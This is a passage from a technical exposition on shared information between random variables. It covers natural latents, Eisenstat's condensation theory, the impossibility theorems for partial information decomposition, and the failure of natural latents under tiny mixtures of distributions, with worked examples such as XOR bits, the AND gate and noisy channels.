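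This distribution has no good approximate natural latent either. If a latent has redundancy errors of at most ε, its entropy is at most 2ε, by the theorem on mediators and redunds applied to X1 and X2 with a constant as the mediator. Its mediation error is then at least 1 − 2ε.

The pair (X1, X2), however, is an exact weak natural latent. Any two of the bits determine the third and hence the pair, and the pair fixes all three bits, so they are independent given the pair. Any two of the four possible triples differ in exactly two bits, so a mediator value that allowed more than one triple would leave the bits dependent. Every exact mediator therefore determines all three bits, and C_W rises from zero for any two observables to 2 bits for all three.

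Under weak redundancy, everything in case E counts as shared, although any two observables are independent. Whether this is reasonable depends on what each observer can see. If three people each see two of the bits, each can work out the whole system and knows that the others can too. If they see one bit each, they have no information in common. Any measure that counts jointly held information as shared treats these two situations alike. Case E also creates problems for the axioms that theorists have proposed for measures of redundancy.

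### Grouping observables into two chunks

For approximate latents, the weak condition gives worse bounds than the strong one. Suppose that R has weak redundancy errors of at most ε and that M has mediation error δ. Applying the earlier proof to one observable at a time gives

H(R|M) ≤ (n−1)δ + nε

The factor n − 1 is sometimes unavoidable. One example is n bits that are random except that the number of ones is always even. A constant then has a mediation error of 1 bit. The whole sequence is an exact weak redund, and its entropy given the constant is n − 1 bits.

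Wentworth and Lorell usually address this by grouping the observables into two or three large chunks and requiring that each chunk determine the latent. The bound is then δ + 2ε, where ε is now the error for a chunk.

Their standard example is a die of unknown bias. Suppose every combination of its six probabilities is equally likely beforehand, and let R be whether most of 1,001 rolls come up even. Given the other 1,000 rolls, a single roll affects R only if exactly 500 of them are even, which has a probability of 0.0019. The weak redundancy error is therefore 0.0019 bits. But with 1,001 observables and an exact mediator, the bound is about 1.9 bits, which is useless because R has at most 1 bit of entropy. If the observables are instead a run of 500 rolls and a run of 501, either run leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about R. This error is about forty times as large, but the bound has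 only two such terms and comes to 0.15 bits.

Grouping the rolls doesn't always tighten the bound. When the latent is the bias itself and the errors are stochastic, each of 1,000 rolls adds about 0.0036 bits to what the others reveal about the bias, which gives a bound of 3.6 bits. Two runs of 500 have errors of 2.5 bits each, which gives a bound of 5 bits. The ungrouped bound is better if Bob's latent is an exact mediator, but otherwise it can multiply his mediation error by as much as 999.

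Grouping the observables can also change which latent is natural. For the n bits with an even number of ones, the weak natural latent is the whole sequence. If the sequence is split into two halves, the natural latent is a single bit, whether each half has an odd number of ones, because the latent no longer has to account for dependence within each half.

Some concepts seem to need a condition between weak and strong redundancy. A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's essays objected that no single atom of a dog reveals that it belongs to a dog. The reply agreed, and added that weak redundancy is too weak, since one can remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. A natural compromise is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms determine the latent. But such a latent can be very far from a mediator. For example, a secret can be split among many parts so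 that any 2% of them reveal it and any smaller number reveal nothing, while the parts remain strongly dependent given the secret.

The reply suggested that such constructions need parts with enormous entropy, so a limit on each part's entropy might exclude them. But Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing scheme needs only about log₂ n bits for each of n parts, so the limit would have to be very tight.

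### One latent for each subset

A single latent can be a poor description when different groups of observables share different things. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 essay gave the example of three boxes of donuts. All three have the same ratio of big to small donuts, but only boxes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. If the observables are large batches, one from each box, the system has no strong natural latent, because the size ratio alone doesn't explain the dependence between boxes 1 and 2, and box 3 doesn't reveal the flavour ratio that the other two share. The two ratios together are approximately a weak natural latent, but a single variable combining them doesn't show which boxes share which ratio.

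Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) instead allows one latent Y_A for each non-empty subset A of the observables. For the donuts, the size ratio goes in Y_{1,2,3}, the flavour ratio in Y_{1,2}, and the remaining details of each batch in Y_{1}, Y_{2} or Y_{3}. The only rule is that the latents whose subsets contain i must together determine Xi.

The theory measures how efficiently these latents answer questions. To answer a question about a set B of observables, a reader has to look up every latent whose subset overlaps B. The conditioned score is the cost in bits:

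score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_C with C strictly containing A)

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The conditioning is fair because a reader who looks up Y_A also looks up every latent with a larger subset. The latents that the reader looks up determine X_B, the observables in B, so the score is at least H(X_B).

*Elementary Condensation* (2026), an online essay, computes the score for a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then chosen with equal probability from two words on that topic. The best arrangement stores the topic under {1,2,3} and each word's remaining bit under that word's own subset. A second arrangement has no shared latent and stores each word in full. A third wrongly stores the topic under {2,3}, so word 1 must be stored in full. The table gives the scores in bits.

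| Question | Joint entropy | Topic under {1,2,3} | No shared latent | Topic under {2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every question. Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each latent Y_A is a function of any single observable in A, which is strong redundancy within the subset. Second, each latent depends on the others only through those with larger subsets. The second condition corresponds to mediation, because it implies, for example, that the latents involving X1 and those involving X2 are independent given the latents that involve both.

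### When two condensations agree

By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, if two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every subset A, the latents for A and its supersets in one condensation determine the corresponding latents in the other. Individual latents need not match. Suppose that all three observables contain a bit T, and that X1 and X2 also contain a bit U. Both agents assign T to {1,2,3}, but one can assign U to {1,2} while the other assigns the exclusive-or of U and T. Neither of these two bits determines the other alone, but each does once T is given.

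The proof in the exact case applies the theorem on mediators and redunds repeatedly. Let Y and Z be the two condensations and let A be {1,2,3}. A latent in Y whose subset contains A is a function of X1 and also of X2. X1 is a function of the Z latents that involve 1, and X2 is a function of those that involve 2. These two groups of Z latents are independent given the ones that involve both 1 and 2, so the ones that involve both determine the Y latent. Repeating the step with X3 shows that the Z latents that involve all three indices determine the Y latent.

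For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat's general theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty in terms of how far the two conditions fail. Information about a concept may also leak into the latents for neighbouring subsets, so an agent may need a somewhat larger group of latents to recover the concept.

Case E has no perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, any latent for two or more of the bits would have to be a function of each of them, and hence constant. The three bits would then have to be stored separately, and a question about all three would require reading 3 bits instead of 2. Another arrangement files X1 under {1,3} and X2 under {2,3}, from which a reader can compute X3. A question about all three bits then requires reading 2 bits, but a question about X3 alone also requires 2 instead of 1. Each arrangement requires one extra bit on a single question, but only the second has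 shared latents.

### Condensations and natural latents

Several results from 2026 connect the two theories. Suppose a condensation's score exceeds the joint entropy by at most ε for every question. Then all the latents that involve at least two observables, taken together, form an approximate weak natural latent, with mediation and weak redundancy errors of at most ε each. Redundancy holds because a question about any n − 1 of the n observables requires looking up all of these latents, and the excess score for that question is at least the uncertainty about the latents that remains once those n − 1 observables are known. The same construction works for any smaller set of observables, so one condensation provides many weak natural latents.

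The latent for the whole set is always approximately a strong redund, because answering a question about any single observable requires looking up that latent. It is also an approximate mediator, and so a strong natural latent, if the latents for smaller sets of two or more observables add almost no information to it.

Conversely, a strong natural latent gives a condensation. File Λ under the whole set and each Xi under its own subset, and leave the other latents constant. The score is then

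score(B) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xi|Λ)

where the sum runs over the observables in B. This exceeds H(X_B) by H(Λ|X_B) plus the dependence that Λ leaves within B. If the mediation error and the redundancy errors of Λ are each at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε.

The uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case of the agreement theorem. Two exact natural latents over the same observables give two perfect condensations, and no set of observables is larger than the whole set, so the theorem implies that the two latents determine each other.

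A weak natural latent doesn't give a condensation in this way, since case E has an exact weak natural latent but no perfect condensation. A coin of unknown bias is also a problem if each flip is a separate observable, because answering a question about one flip then requires looking up the whole bias. Almost perfect condensation, a relaxed version of the theory, requires only that any sufficiently large group of the observables in A approximately determine Y_A. This is close to the compromise that seems necessary for the dog's atoms. An agreement theorem still holds, with weaker guarantees when the subsets of different latents are nearly the same.

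The theory provides no method for finding a good condensation, and the number of subsets roughly doubles with each additional observable. *Elementary Condensation* applies the score to features extracted from small language models, including GPT-2 small. It compares a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each internal state using a few active features out of many, with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On synthetic data with seven planted yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder's features got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. Principal components did better when the shared fact was which of 50 words opened the prompt, because a few coarse splits of the 50 words carry more information than a few features that each recognise one word. The experiments rank methods of extracting features, but they don't test the agreement theorem.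 Testing it would require comparing the concepts that two low-scoring descriptions assign to the same subsets.

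## Redundancy in partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID) assigns amounts of information to groups of observables, whereas condensation assigns variables to them. Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced PID in 2010 to describe how several sources inform an observer about a target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two extremes with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same message, the information is redundant because either letter is enough. If one contains an encrypted message and the other the key, the information is synergistic because neither letter reveals anything about the message alone.

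### Four amounts and three equations

Let X1 and X2 be the sources and T the target. PID splits the information that the sources have about T into four amounts. Red is the redundant information, which either source provides alone. Unq1 is what only X1 provides, Unq2 is what only X2 provides, and Syn is the synergy, which the sources provide only together. The amounts must satisfy

I(X1;T) = Red + Unq1

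I(X2;T) = Red + Unq2

I(X1,X2;T) = Red + Unq1 + Unq2 + Syn

Three equations can't fix four unknowns, so PID needs one more definition. Most theorists define redundancy and calculate the rest from it. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

Red − Syn = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|T)

Ordinary entropies therefore determine the difference between redundancy and synergy, but neither amount separately. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) gives an example in which the two cancel. The observables are those of case A, which share the bit V and have private bits U1 and U2, and T consists of V and the exclusive-or of the private bits. Intuitively, V is one bit of redundancy and the exclusive-or is one bit of synergy. The difference is zero, as it would be if there were neither.

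If all four amounts must be nonnegative, Red is at least zero, at least the difference above, and at most the smaller of I(X1;T) and I(X2;T). These limits can be far apart. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and let T be 1 only when both are 1 (the AND gate). Each source has 0.311 bits of information about T, and together they have 0.811. The difference is −0.189 bits, so Red can be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits.

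Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed measures. Four of them differ in instructive ways:

- Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, looks at each value of T and asks how much information each source provides about that value. It takes the smaller of the two amounts and averages over the values of T. In the AND gate it gives 0.311 bits.
- BROJA, which takes its name from its authors' initials, assumes that redundancy depends only on how each source relates to T separately. In the AND gate both sources relate to T in the same way, so neither has any unique information, and redundancy is again 0.311 bits.
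- The Gács–Körner measure is the information that the common part of X1 and X2 has about T. In the AND gate the sources are independent, so their common part is constant and the redundancy is zero.
- The shared-exclusions measure imagines two observers, who see X1 = x1 and X2 = x2 respectively. Both know that at least one of these equations holds, and the measure is the average information about T in that shared knowledge. In the AND gate it gives 0.123 bits.

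### An amount and a variable

Redundancy in PID is a number that depends on the target, whereas a redund is a variable defined without reference to a target. In the AND gate, the sources are independent, so the only redund is a constant, yet I_min and BROJA both give 0.311 bits of redundancy. If the target changes from T to X1, the redundancy falls to zero under any non-negative measure, since X2 has no information about X1. In Case A, V is a redund whatever the target.

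The two notions agree when the target T is itself a redund. Each source then determines T, so the lower and upper limits on Red are both H(T), and every non-negative measure gives this value. Conversely, if all the information the sources have about a target is redundant, the target has no stochastic redundancy error, so the sources' information about it can't exceed C_GK.

### A latent's errors as PID amounts

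Now let the target be a latent Λ over the observables X1 and X2. The redundancy error I(Λ;X1|X2) is what X1 adds to X2's information about Λ, which is I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X2;Λ). Substituting the PID equations gives

I(Λ;X1|X2) = Unq1 + Syn

I(Λ;X2|X1) = Unq2 + Syn

Rearranging the formula for Red − Syn gives the mediation error:

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(X1;X2) − Red + Syn

These equations hold for every latent and every choice of redundancy measure. If the measure never gives negative amounts, both redundancy errors are zero exactly when Unq1, Unq2 and Syn are all zero, so that all the information in the data about Λ is redundant. The mediation error is then I(X1;X2) − Red. So, for any such measure, Λ is an exact stochastic natural latent if and only if all the information in the data about Λ is redundant and amounts to I(X1;X2).

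The deterministic redundancy error has one more term, because H(Λ|X1) = Unq2 + Syn + H(Λ|X1,X2). The last term is noise in the latent that the two observables together don't reveal. PID divides up only the information the sources have about the latent, so none of its four amounts includes this noise.

Synergy adds to all three errors. For two runs of a thousand coin flips, the total number of heads has a mediation error of 5.1 bits, which is 1.2 bits more than the runs' mutual information. The total's synergy must therefore be at least 1.2 bits under any non-negative measure.

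The choice of measure matters little for approximate natural latents. Syn can't exceed the smaller of the two redundancy errors, and the equations fix the other three amounts once Syn is known, so two non-negative measures can differ on any amount by at most that error. The table gives the possible values in bits for several latents.

| Latent | Red | Unq1 | Unq2 | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
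| Case B, X1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B, Wyner's fair bit | 0.531 to 0.702 | 0 to 0.171 | 0 to 0.171 | 0 to 0.171 |
| Case D, the bias, 1,000 flips per run | 3.9 to 4.4 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| X3 as a latent for the first two bits of case E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Wyner's bit, I_min and BROJA both give the upper end, 0.702 bits, because the two observables have the same relationship to the bit. This is more than the 0.531 bits of mutual information between the observables. Redundancy about a target can therefore exceed the mutual information of the sources, so a large Red doesn't imply that the observers share a correspondingly large variable.

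According to Liardi and colleagues, I_min, BROJA and two other measures all give the smaller of I(X1;T) and I(X2;T) as the redundancy for a Gaussian pair with a single Gaussian target. For the Gaussian pair in case C with ρ = 0.8, and Wyner's latent as the target, Red is 1.161 bits, Syn is 0.424 bits and the unique amounts are zero. The redundancy error on each side therefore equals the synergy.

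### The target that contains both sources

The measures differ most clearly when T is the pair (X1,X2). In the simplest example, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. I_min gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source provides one bit of information about every value of T. Malte Harder and colleagues objected that the sources provide the same amount of information but not the same information, since X1 reveals only the first bit of T and X2 only the second. They proposed the identity property, which requires redundancy about the pair to equal I(X1;X2). A weaker version, the independent identity property, requires only that redundancy about the pair be zero when the sources are independent.

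Case B tests the measures on dependent sources. The table shows the redundancy, in bits, that each measure gives for two independent bits, the AND gate, and Case B.

| Measure | Independent bits, T = (X1,X2) | Case B, T = (X1,X2) | AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BROJA | 0 | 0.531 | 0.311 |
| I_min | 1 | 1 | 0.311 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.784 | 0.123 |

BROJA has the identity property, so its redundancy in case B is the mutual information between the sources. The Gács–Körner measure gives C_GK, which is zero. Each source then has 1 bit of unique information about T, but T has only 1.469 bits of entropy, so the synergy must be −0.531 bits.

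When the target T is the pair (X1, X2), the Gács–Körner measure also gives negative synergy whenever there is no exact natural latent. Since I(X1;X2|T) is zero, Red − Syn equals I(X1;X2). Taking C_GK as the redundancy gives Syn = C_GK − I(X1;X2), which is minus the mediation error of the common part. This error is zero when an exact natural latent exists, and then no amount is negative.

When two sources X1 and X2 are independent, a redundancy measure based on common information can still split their total information about the target T into non-negative amounts. Banerjee and Griffith conclude that no such measure can do this for independent sources, and they note that any redundancy between such sources must come from the way the target depends on them (called mechanistic redundancy). But for two independent sources, Syn = Red + I(X1;X2|T), so all four amounts are non-negative for every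 value of Red from zero to the smaller of I(X1;T) and I(X2;T). In the AND gate, the Gács–Körner measure gives no redundancy, 0.311 bits of unique information for each source and 0.189 bits of synergy.

A less strict measure of redundancy is the largest information I(Q;T) that a variable Q can have about the target T when Q adds nothing about T to either source alone. For the AND gate, the best Q is the OR of the two input bits. An observer who sees that one input is 1 already knows Q, and an observer who sees that it is 0 already knows T, so Q adds nothing about T in either case. This Q has 0.123 bits of information about T, and again no amount in the decomposition is negative.

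The AND gate shows that the common part can miss redundancy entirely. The two sources are equally useful for predicting T, and I_min and BROJA count all the information either one gives about T as redundant, but no variable that both observers can compute contains any of it. The negative amounts come from dependent sources, as in case B. Liardi and colleagues list the Gács–Körner measure among those that give negative amounts with only two sources.

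*Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* rejects Wyner common information, C_W, as a measure of redundancy because adding an observable can increase it. Adding a source should never increase redundancy, since any information that three sources each provide is also provided by any two of them.

Researchers still dispute whether two independent bits should have zero redundancy about their pair. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, defend the shared-exclusions value. Suppose both bits are 0. One observer has seen X1 = 0 and the other X2 = 0, so both can rule out the outcome where both bits are 1. This raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. Both observers know this, but it isn't a redund, because for some outcomes they rule out different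 things, and neither can tell which outcome the other has ruled out.

### Three one-bit amounts in two bits

With three sources there are 18 amounts instead of four, because information can be available in more ways. One is the amount of information that X1 provides alone and that X2 and X3 provide only together. With four sources there are 166.

Case E is a problem for these longer lists. Let the sources be its three bits, where X3 is the exclusive-or of X1 and X2, and let T be all three bits together. Any two bits determine the third, so T has 2 bits of entropy and is the same, up to relabeling, as each of the pairs (X1,X2), (X1,X3) and (X2,X3).

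Since X1 and X2 are independent, the independent identity property requires that their redundancy about the pair (X1,X2) be zero. T is a relabelling of that pair, and relabelling the target shouldn't change any amounts, so their redundancy about T must be zero too. The same argument applies to the other two pairs. Each source therefore provides one bit about T that doesn't overlap with the others, and these bits add up to 3. But the sources provide only 2 bits in total, so some other amount in the decomposition must be negative.

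Johannes Rauh and colleagues published this argument in 2014. Matthias and colleagues show that it needs only three assumptions: no amount is negative (local positivity), the independent identity property holds, and a one-to-one relabelling of the outcomes changes nothing (re-encoding invariance). They also prove it for any number of sources, three or more. Any two of the assumptions can hold together.

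I_min does not satisfy the independent identity property. In case E, it counts one bit as available from each source alone and the other as available from any two sources, for a correct total of 2 bits. But it assigns one bit of redundancy to observers who see independent coin tosses. BROJA avoids the problem only because it is defined for just two sources.

Each of the three one-bit amounts is information that one source provides alone and the other two provide together. These bits are separate in the sense that no two sources individually provide the same one, but any two bits determine the third. A sum of amounts can't represent that dependence. Case E has no perfect condensation for the same reason.

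### The chain rule for targets

The independent identity property is controversial, so one might hope to avoid the conflict by dropping it. Matthias and colleagues prove that a conflict remains even among properties that ordinary mutual information has, and it already appears with two sources. Besides local positivity and re-encoding invariance, the theorem concerns the target chain rule. For a target with two components, this rule requires that

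Red(T1,T2) = Red(T1) + Red(T2|T1)

where Red(T2|T1) is the redundancy about T2 for each fixed value of T1, averaged over those values. Mutual information has a chain rule of the same form. The theorem states that no measure of redundancy satisfies all three properties.

The proof reuses the bits of case E, with X1 and X2 as the sources and the pair (X1,X3) as the target. The first term, the redundancy about X1, is zero because X2 has no information about X1. The second term, the redundancy about X3 given X1, is also zero because the source X1 is then constant and can't share any information with X2. The total is 0 bits.

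If X3 is taken first, the redundancy about it is zero, because neither source alone has any information about X3. Once X3 is fixed, each source determines the other, so both determine X1. The redundancy about X1 is then 1 bit, which makes the total 1 bit. The two calculations differ only in the order of the target's components, so the chain rule and invariance can't both hold.

The proof needs only two consequences of local positivity, that a source with no information about the target shares none of it, and that two sources which each determine the target share all of it. The theorem can therefore apply even to a measure that gives some negative amounts.

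Liardi and colleagues independently found a closely related result, that the target chain rule is incompatible with Williams and Beer's original axioms. These axioms require that the order of the sources not matter, that the redundancy of a single source equal its mutual information with the target, and that adding a source never increase redundancy. They trace the conflict to conditioning on part of the target, which can turn independent sources into exact copies. This affects redundancy because, unlike a single source's mutual information with the target, redundancy depends on how the sources relate to each other.

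The shared-exclusions measure keeps the chain rule and invariance, so it has to allow negative amounts. When the sources X1 and X2 are bits and the target X3 is their XOR, it gives a redundancy of −0.585 bits, although neither source alone has any information about X3. Suppose both sources are 0, so X3 is also 0. Anyone who sees either source knows that at least one of them is 0. X3 is 0 in only one of the three outcomes left, so this shared knowledge lowers the probability of the true value from 1/2 to 1/3. Matthias and colleagues accept this as a possible justification, but they put the burden of proof on anyone whose measure gives negative amounts.

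A measure can also keep local positivity and the chain rule by giving up invariance. Matthias and colleagues construct one that adds up the redundancy component by component, in the order in which the target lists them. Its results for the target in the proof are:

| Order of the target | Red | Unq1 | Unq2 | Syn | Unq1 + Syn | Unq2 + Syn | Red − Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, then X3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
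| X3, then X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four amounts change with the order, but the last three columns don't. If the target is a latent, those columns determine its two redundancy errors and its mediation error. These errors are ordinary conditional mutual informations, so they are never negative and don't depend on labels. The redundancy errors also satisfy a chain rule when the latent has several components. The conflict arises only in separating unique information from synergy.

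### Equal amounts, different totals

In *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) argue that choosing different axioms can't solve the problem, because a list of amounts leaves out the relations between them. As evidence, they present two three-source systems that have the same 18 amounts but different total information.

The next example uses three independent copies of case E. In each copy, source 1 receives the first bit, source 2 the second and source 3 their exclusive-or. The target consists of source 1's bit from the first copy, source 2's bit from the second and source 3's bit from the third. Each target bit can be recovered from the source that holds it, or from the other two sources together. The list therefore has three one-bit amounts, and its other amounts are zero. The three target bits are independent, so the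 sources together have 3 bits of information about the target.

The second system is the same except that the third bit of the target always equals the exclusive-or of the first two. Any single source still has no information about the bits of the target that it doesn't hold, and any two sources can still recover all of them. The list of amounts is the same, but the target now has only 2 bits of entropy, so the sources have only 2 bits of information about it. No formula can therefore calculate the total from these amounts.

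This result depends on how Lyu and colleagues assign the amounts. They list the components of the target and assign each one to the groups of sources that can recover it, which they regard as the basic meaning of the labels, prior to any axiom. But in the second system, the first two bits of the target determine the third, so we can leave the third out. We can also let source 3 record the exclusive-or of its bits from the first and third copies in place of its bit from the third. These changes only relabel the outcomes, because each source and the target contain the same information as before. The same procedure now gives two one-bit amounts, which add up to the correct total of 2 bits.

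The procedure therefore violates re-encoding invariance. A theorist who requires invariance can reject the procedure. I_min, for example, depends only on probabilities, so it satisfies the PID equations in both systems. The two systems still show that the equations are incompatible with this natural reading of the labels.

Lyu and colleagues also offer a partial repair for three variables when the target is all three together. The information that one variable shares with the other two jointly appears three times in the list, but their version counts it only twice, so the three one-bit amounts in case E give 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The correction works because it adds a known relation between the amounts. Lyu and colleagues expect larger systems to need such relations stated explicitly, possibly as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points.

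### What the theorems affect

The impossibility results show that no single additive account of how much several observables share can work for every distribution and keep all the properties in question. These results would affect natural latents if someone tried to use natural latents for such an account, for example by claiming that three observables always contain a definite number of bits common to all three, further bits common to each pair, and so on, with everything adding up to the total.

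A natural latent for X1 and X2 is a variable that explains the dependence between them and that each of them determines. Both conditions can be stated in terms of entropies, without a partial information decomposition. The proof that a mediator determines every redund uses the chain rule for mutual information and does not separate unique information from synergy. Whether a pair has an exact natural latent therefore does not depend on the choice of redundancy measure, and neither does the result that any two exact natural latents determine each other.

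The same holds for three or more observables. Case E has an exact weak natural latent but no strong one, and neither fact depends on how much information X1 and X2 share about the whole system, which is the quantity theorists disagree about.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. If observables have no good natural latent, the errors are large, and anyone who knows the distribution can calculate them for any proposed latent. When PID axioms conflict, theorists can still calculate redundancy, but their definitions measure different things. In case B, redundancies of 0, 0.531, 0.784 and 1 bit about the same target are each correct under a different definition.

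### Whether better axioms could help

Matthias and colleagues argue that the theorems exclude particular combinations of properties rather than the whole PID project. Their theorems leave open whether a measure could have all the properties on a restricted class of distributions, or on continuous variables only. Matthias and colleagues also mention neural networks whose neurons learn by optimising PID amounts, which work even though the interpretation of those amounts is disputed.

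Liardi and colleagues encoded 20 properties and the known theorems about them in Z3, a program that checks whether logical statements can hold together. Given Williams and Beer's axioms, the known theorems for two sources exclude only the target chain rule, so the other 19 properties might be compatible. For more sources, the largest combination the theorems don't exclude has 18 properties, and it omits local positivity for three or more sources. Keeping local positivity requires dropping the interchangeability of sources and target, and also either re-encoding invariance or both identity properties.

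No existing measure reaches these limits. BROJA comes closest, with 16 properties, but is defined only for two sources. Liardi and colleagues suggest that nobody may have found the best measure yet, or that there may be further conflicts nobody has proved. Results so far give some support to both explanations. Researchers have continued to find new conflicts, but Liardi and colleagues also report that one published incompatibility was wrong and that the proof of another relied on an unstated assumption.

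Better axioms could still produce a more convincing measure, but no measure can have the full combination of properties that the theorems exclude. A measure that satisfies re-encoding invariance and the two weak conditions on redundancy cannot also satisfy the target chain rule. Artemy Kolchinsky has suggested abandoning the PID equations, so that redundancy and synergy no longer have to add up to the total. Matthias and colleagues object that the result is no longer a decomposition of mutual information. That would not matter to someone who only wants to know whether two observers share a particular variable.

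## Which latents two agents must share, premise by premise

Natural latents don't depend on any disputed measure of redundancy, but the argument that two agents must share them has premises of its own:

1. Alice and Bob give the same probabilities to the data.
2. They divide the data into the same observables, X1 and X2.
3. In each agent's model, the latent is a mediator, so X1 and X2 are independent given it.
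4. One joint distribution covers the data and both latents.
5. Therefore each agent's latent determines whatever every mediator determines.

The only variables that every mediator determines are the common part of X1 and X2 and its functions. For most pairs the common part is constant, so the useful form of the argument is approximate. If each observable alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about a variable, a latent with mediation error δ leaves at most δ + 2ε bits of uncertainty about it.

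### Nearly the same probabilities

Two agents who learn from finite data will rarely end up with exactly the same probabilities, so the argument should also hold when their probabilities differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, June 2024) gives a counterexample where it fails.

In their example, X1 and X2 are the input and output of a channel, each a string of a million bits. If the channel works, X1 is random and X2 is an exact copy. If it is broken, X1 and X2 are independent random strings. Alice assigns probability 2^−50 to the channel being broken, and Bob assigns the same probability to it working.

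Alice's natural latent is X1, which is an exact mediator. X2 determines X1 unless the channel is broken, so X2 leaves about 2^−50 × 1,000,000 bits of uncertainty about it, or a billionth of a bit. Bob's natural latent is a constant. It has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the mutual information of the strings, which is also about a billionth of a bit under his probabilities. Both latents are therefore natural to within a billionth of a bit, but Alice's has a million bits of information about the data and Bob's has none.

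Wentworth and Lorell measure the agents' disagreement by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The relative entropy is about 50 bits in either direction, because each agent would need about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view. If the strings have N bits and the small probability is 1/N², the latents' errors are about 1/N and the relative entropies about 2 log₂ N, but the latents differ by N bits. So no bound on this difference can be proportional to the relative entropy.

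The theorem on mediators and redunds applies to one distribution at a time, so this doesn't contradict it. Under Alice's probabilities, Bob's constant leaves nearly a million bits unexplained. A mediation error is an average over outcomes, and the constant fails on the outcomes where the strings match, which Alice expects and Bob gives very little probability.

One reply is that these two agents are not close to agreeing. Alice expects the strings to match and Bob expects them to differ, so a single observation would show that one of them is wrong. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the main remaining loophole in the argument, but notes that the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment. A reader of the 2024 post doubted that the result was a defect, arguing that one short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how neuroscientists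 model the brain.

The problem also arises between agents whose probabilities are close by ordinary standards. Suppose Alice gives the working channel a probability of 0.001, and Bob still gives it 2^−50. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.001, both relative entropies are below 0.04 bits, and they would need about a thousand observations to notice the difference. Under Alice's probabilities, Bob's constant leaves about 1,000 bits unexplained, because one time in a thousand the strings share a million bits.

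Gács–Körner common information collapses under 1% noise for a related reason, and *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) calls this essentially the tiny-mixtures problem. In both cases, rare outcomes determine the result. But noise in a single bit destroys only the exact common part. The bit remains an approximate redund, because a rare event can't change much when it affects only one bit. A rare event that affects a million bits can change the approximate latents as well.

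The guarantee returns under a stricter kind of agreement, in which no outcome is more than c times as likely for Bob as for Alice. If Alice's latent has a redundancy error of ε on her probabilities, it then has at most cε on Bob's. This is because the uncertainty H(Λ|X2) is an average of −log₂ p(λ|x2), which is never negative. Averaging Alice's values of −log₂ p(λ|x2) with Bob's probabilities instead of hers gives at most c times her uncertainty, and the uncertainty on Bob's probabilities can't exceed that average. Bob's latent therefore leaves at most δ + 2cε bits of uncertainty about hers.

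In the original example, c is about 2^50, which turns a billionth of a bit into about a million bits. The agents therefore have to agree to within a modest factor on the probabilities of rare outcomes, which are the hardest to estimate from data.

### Latents that suit both distributions

Another repair is to put a stricter condition on the latent. Wentworth and Lorell do this in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, which grew out of the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. They mix several distributions over the same observables and use the same conditional distribution of the latent given the data for all of them. If the latent's errors stay below ε for every choice of mixture weights, it is natural to within ε for each distribution in the mixture, because the weights can put all the probability on any one of them.

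They also argue that it is enough if small shifts in the weights don't change the errors to first order. For redundancy errors, even this condition is unnecessary, because the mixture's error is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. A distribution with weight α therefore has an error at most 1/α times the mixture's.

The first-order condition seems too weak for the mediation error. Suppose X2 is a copy of a fair bit X1 in one distribution and its opposite in the other. In an even mixture the bits are independent, so a constant latent has no mediation error, and a small shift in the weights changes the error only to second order. But in each distribution alone, the constant has a mediation error of one bit. The stronger condition, which covers all weights, correctly rules out the constant.

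In the million-bit string example, Alice's X1 and Bob's constant both fail the stronger condition, since each has an error of a million bits at one extreme of the weights. A latent that does well equals the copied string if X1 and X2 match, and "blank" if they differ. It is an almost perfect mediator in every mixture. Given either observable alone, the only uncertainty about this latent is whether the strings match. That uncertainty is at most one bit, and far less than a billionth of a bit under either Alice's or Bob's original probabilities.

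Alice's X1 and Bob's constant both approximate this latent, which Alice thinks is almost never blank and Bob thinks is almost always blank. A reader of the 2024 post similarly suggested that realistic agents would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis about the channel. But the premises don't require Bob to do so, because the constant is good enough under his own probabilities.

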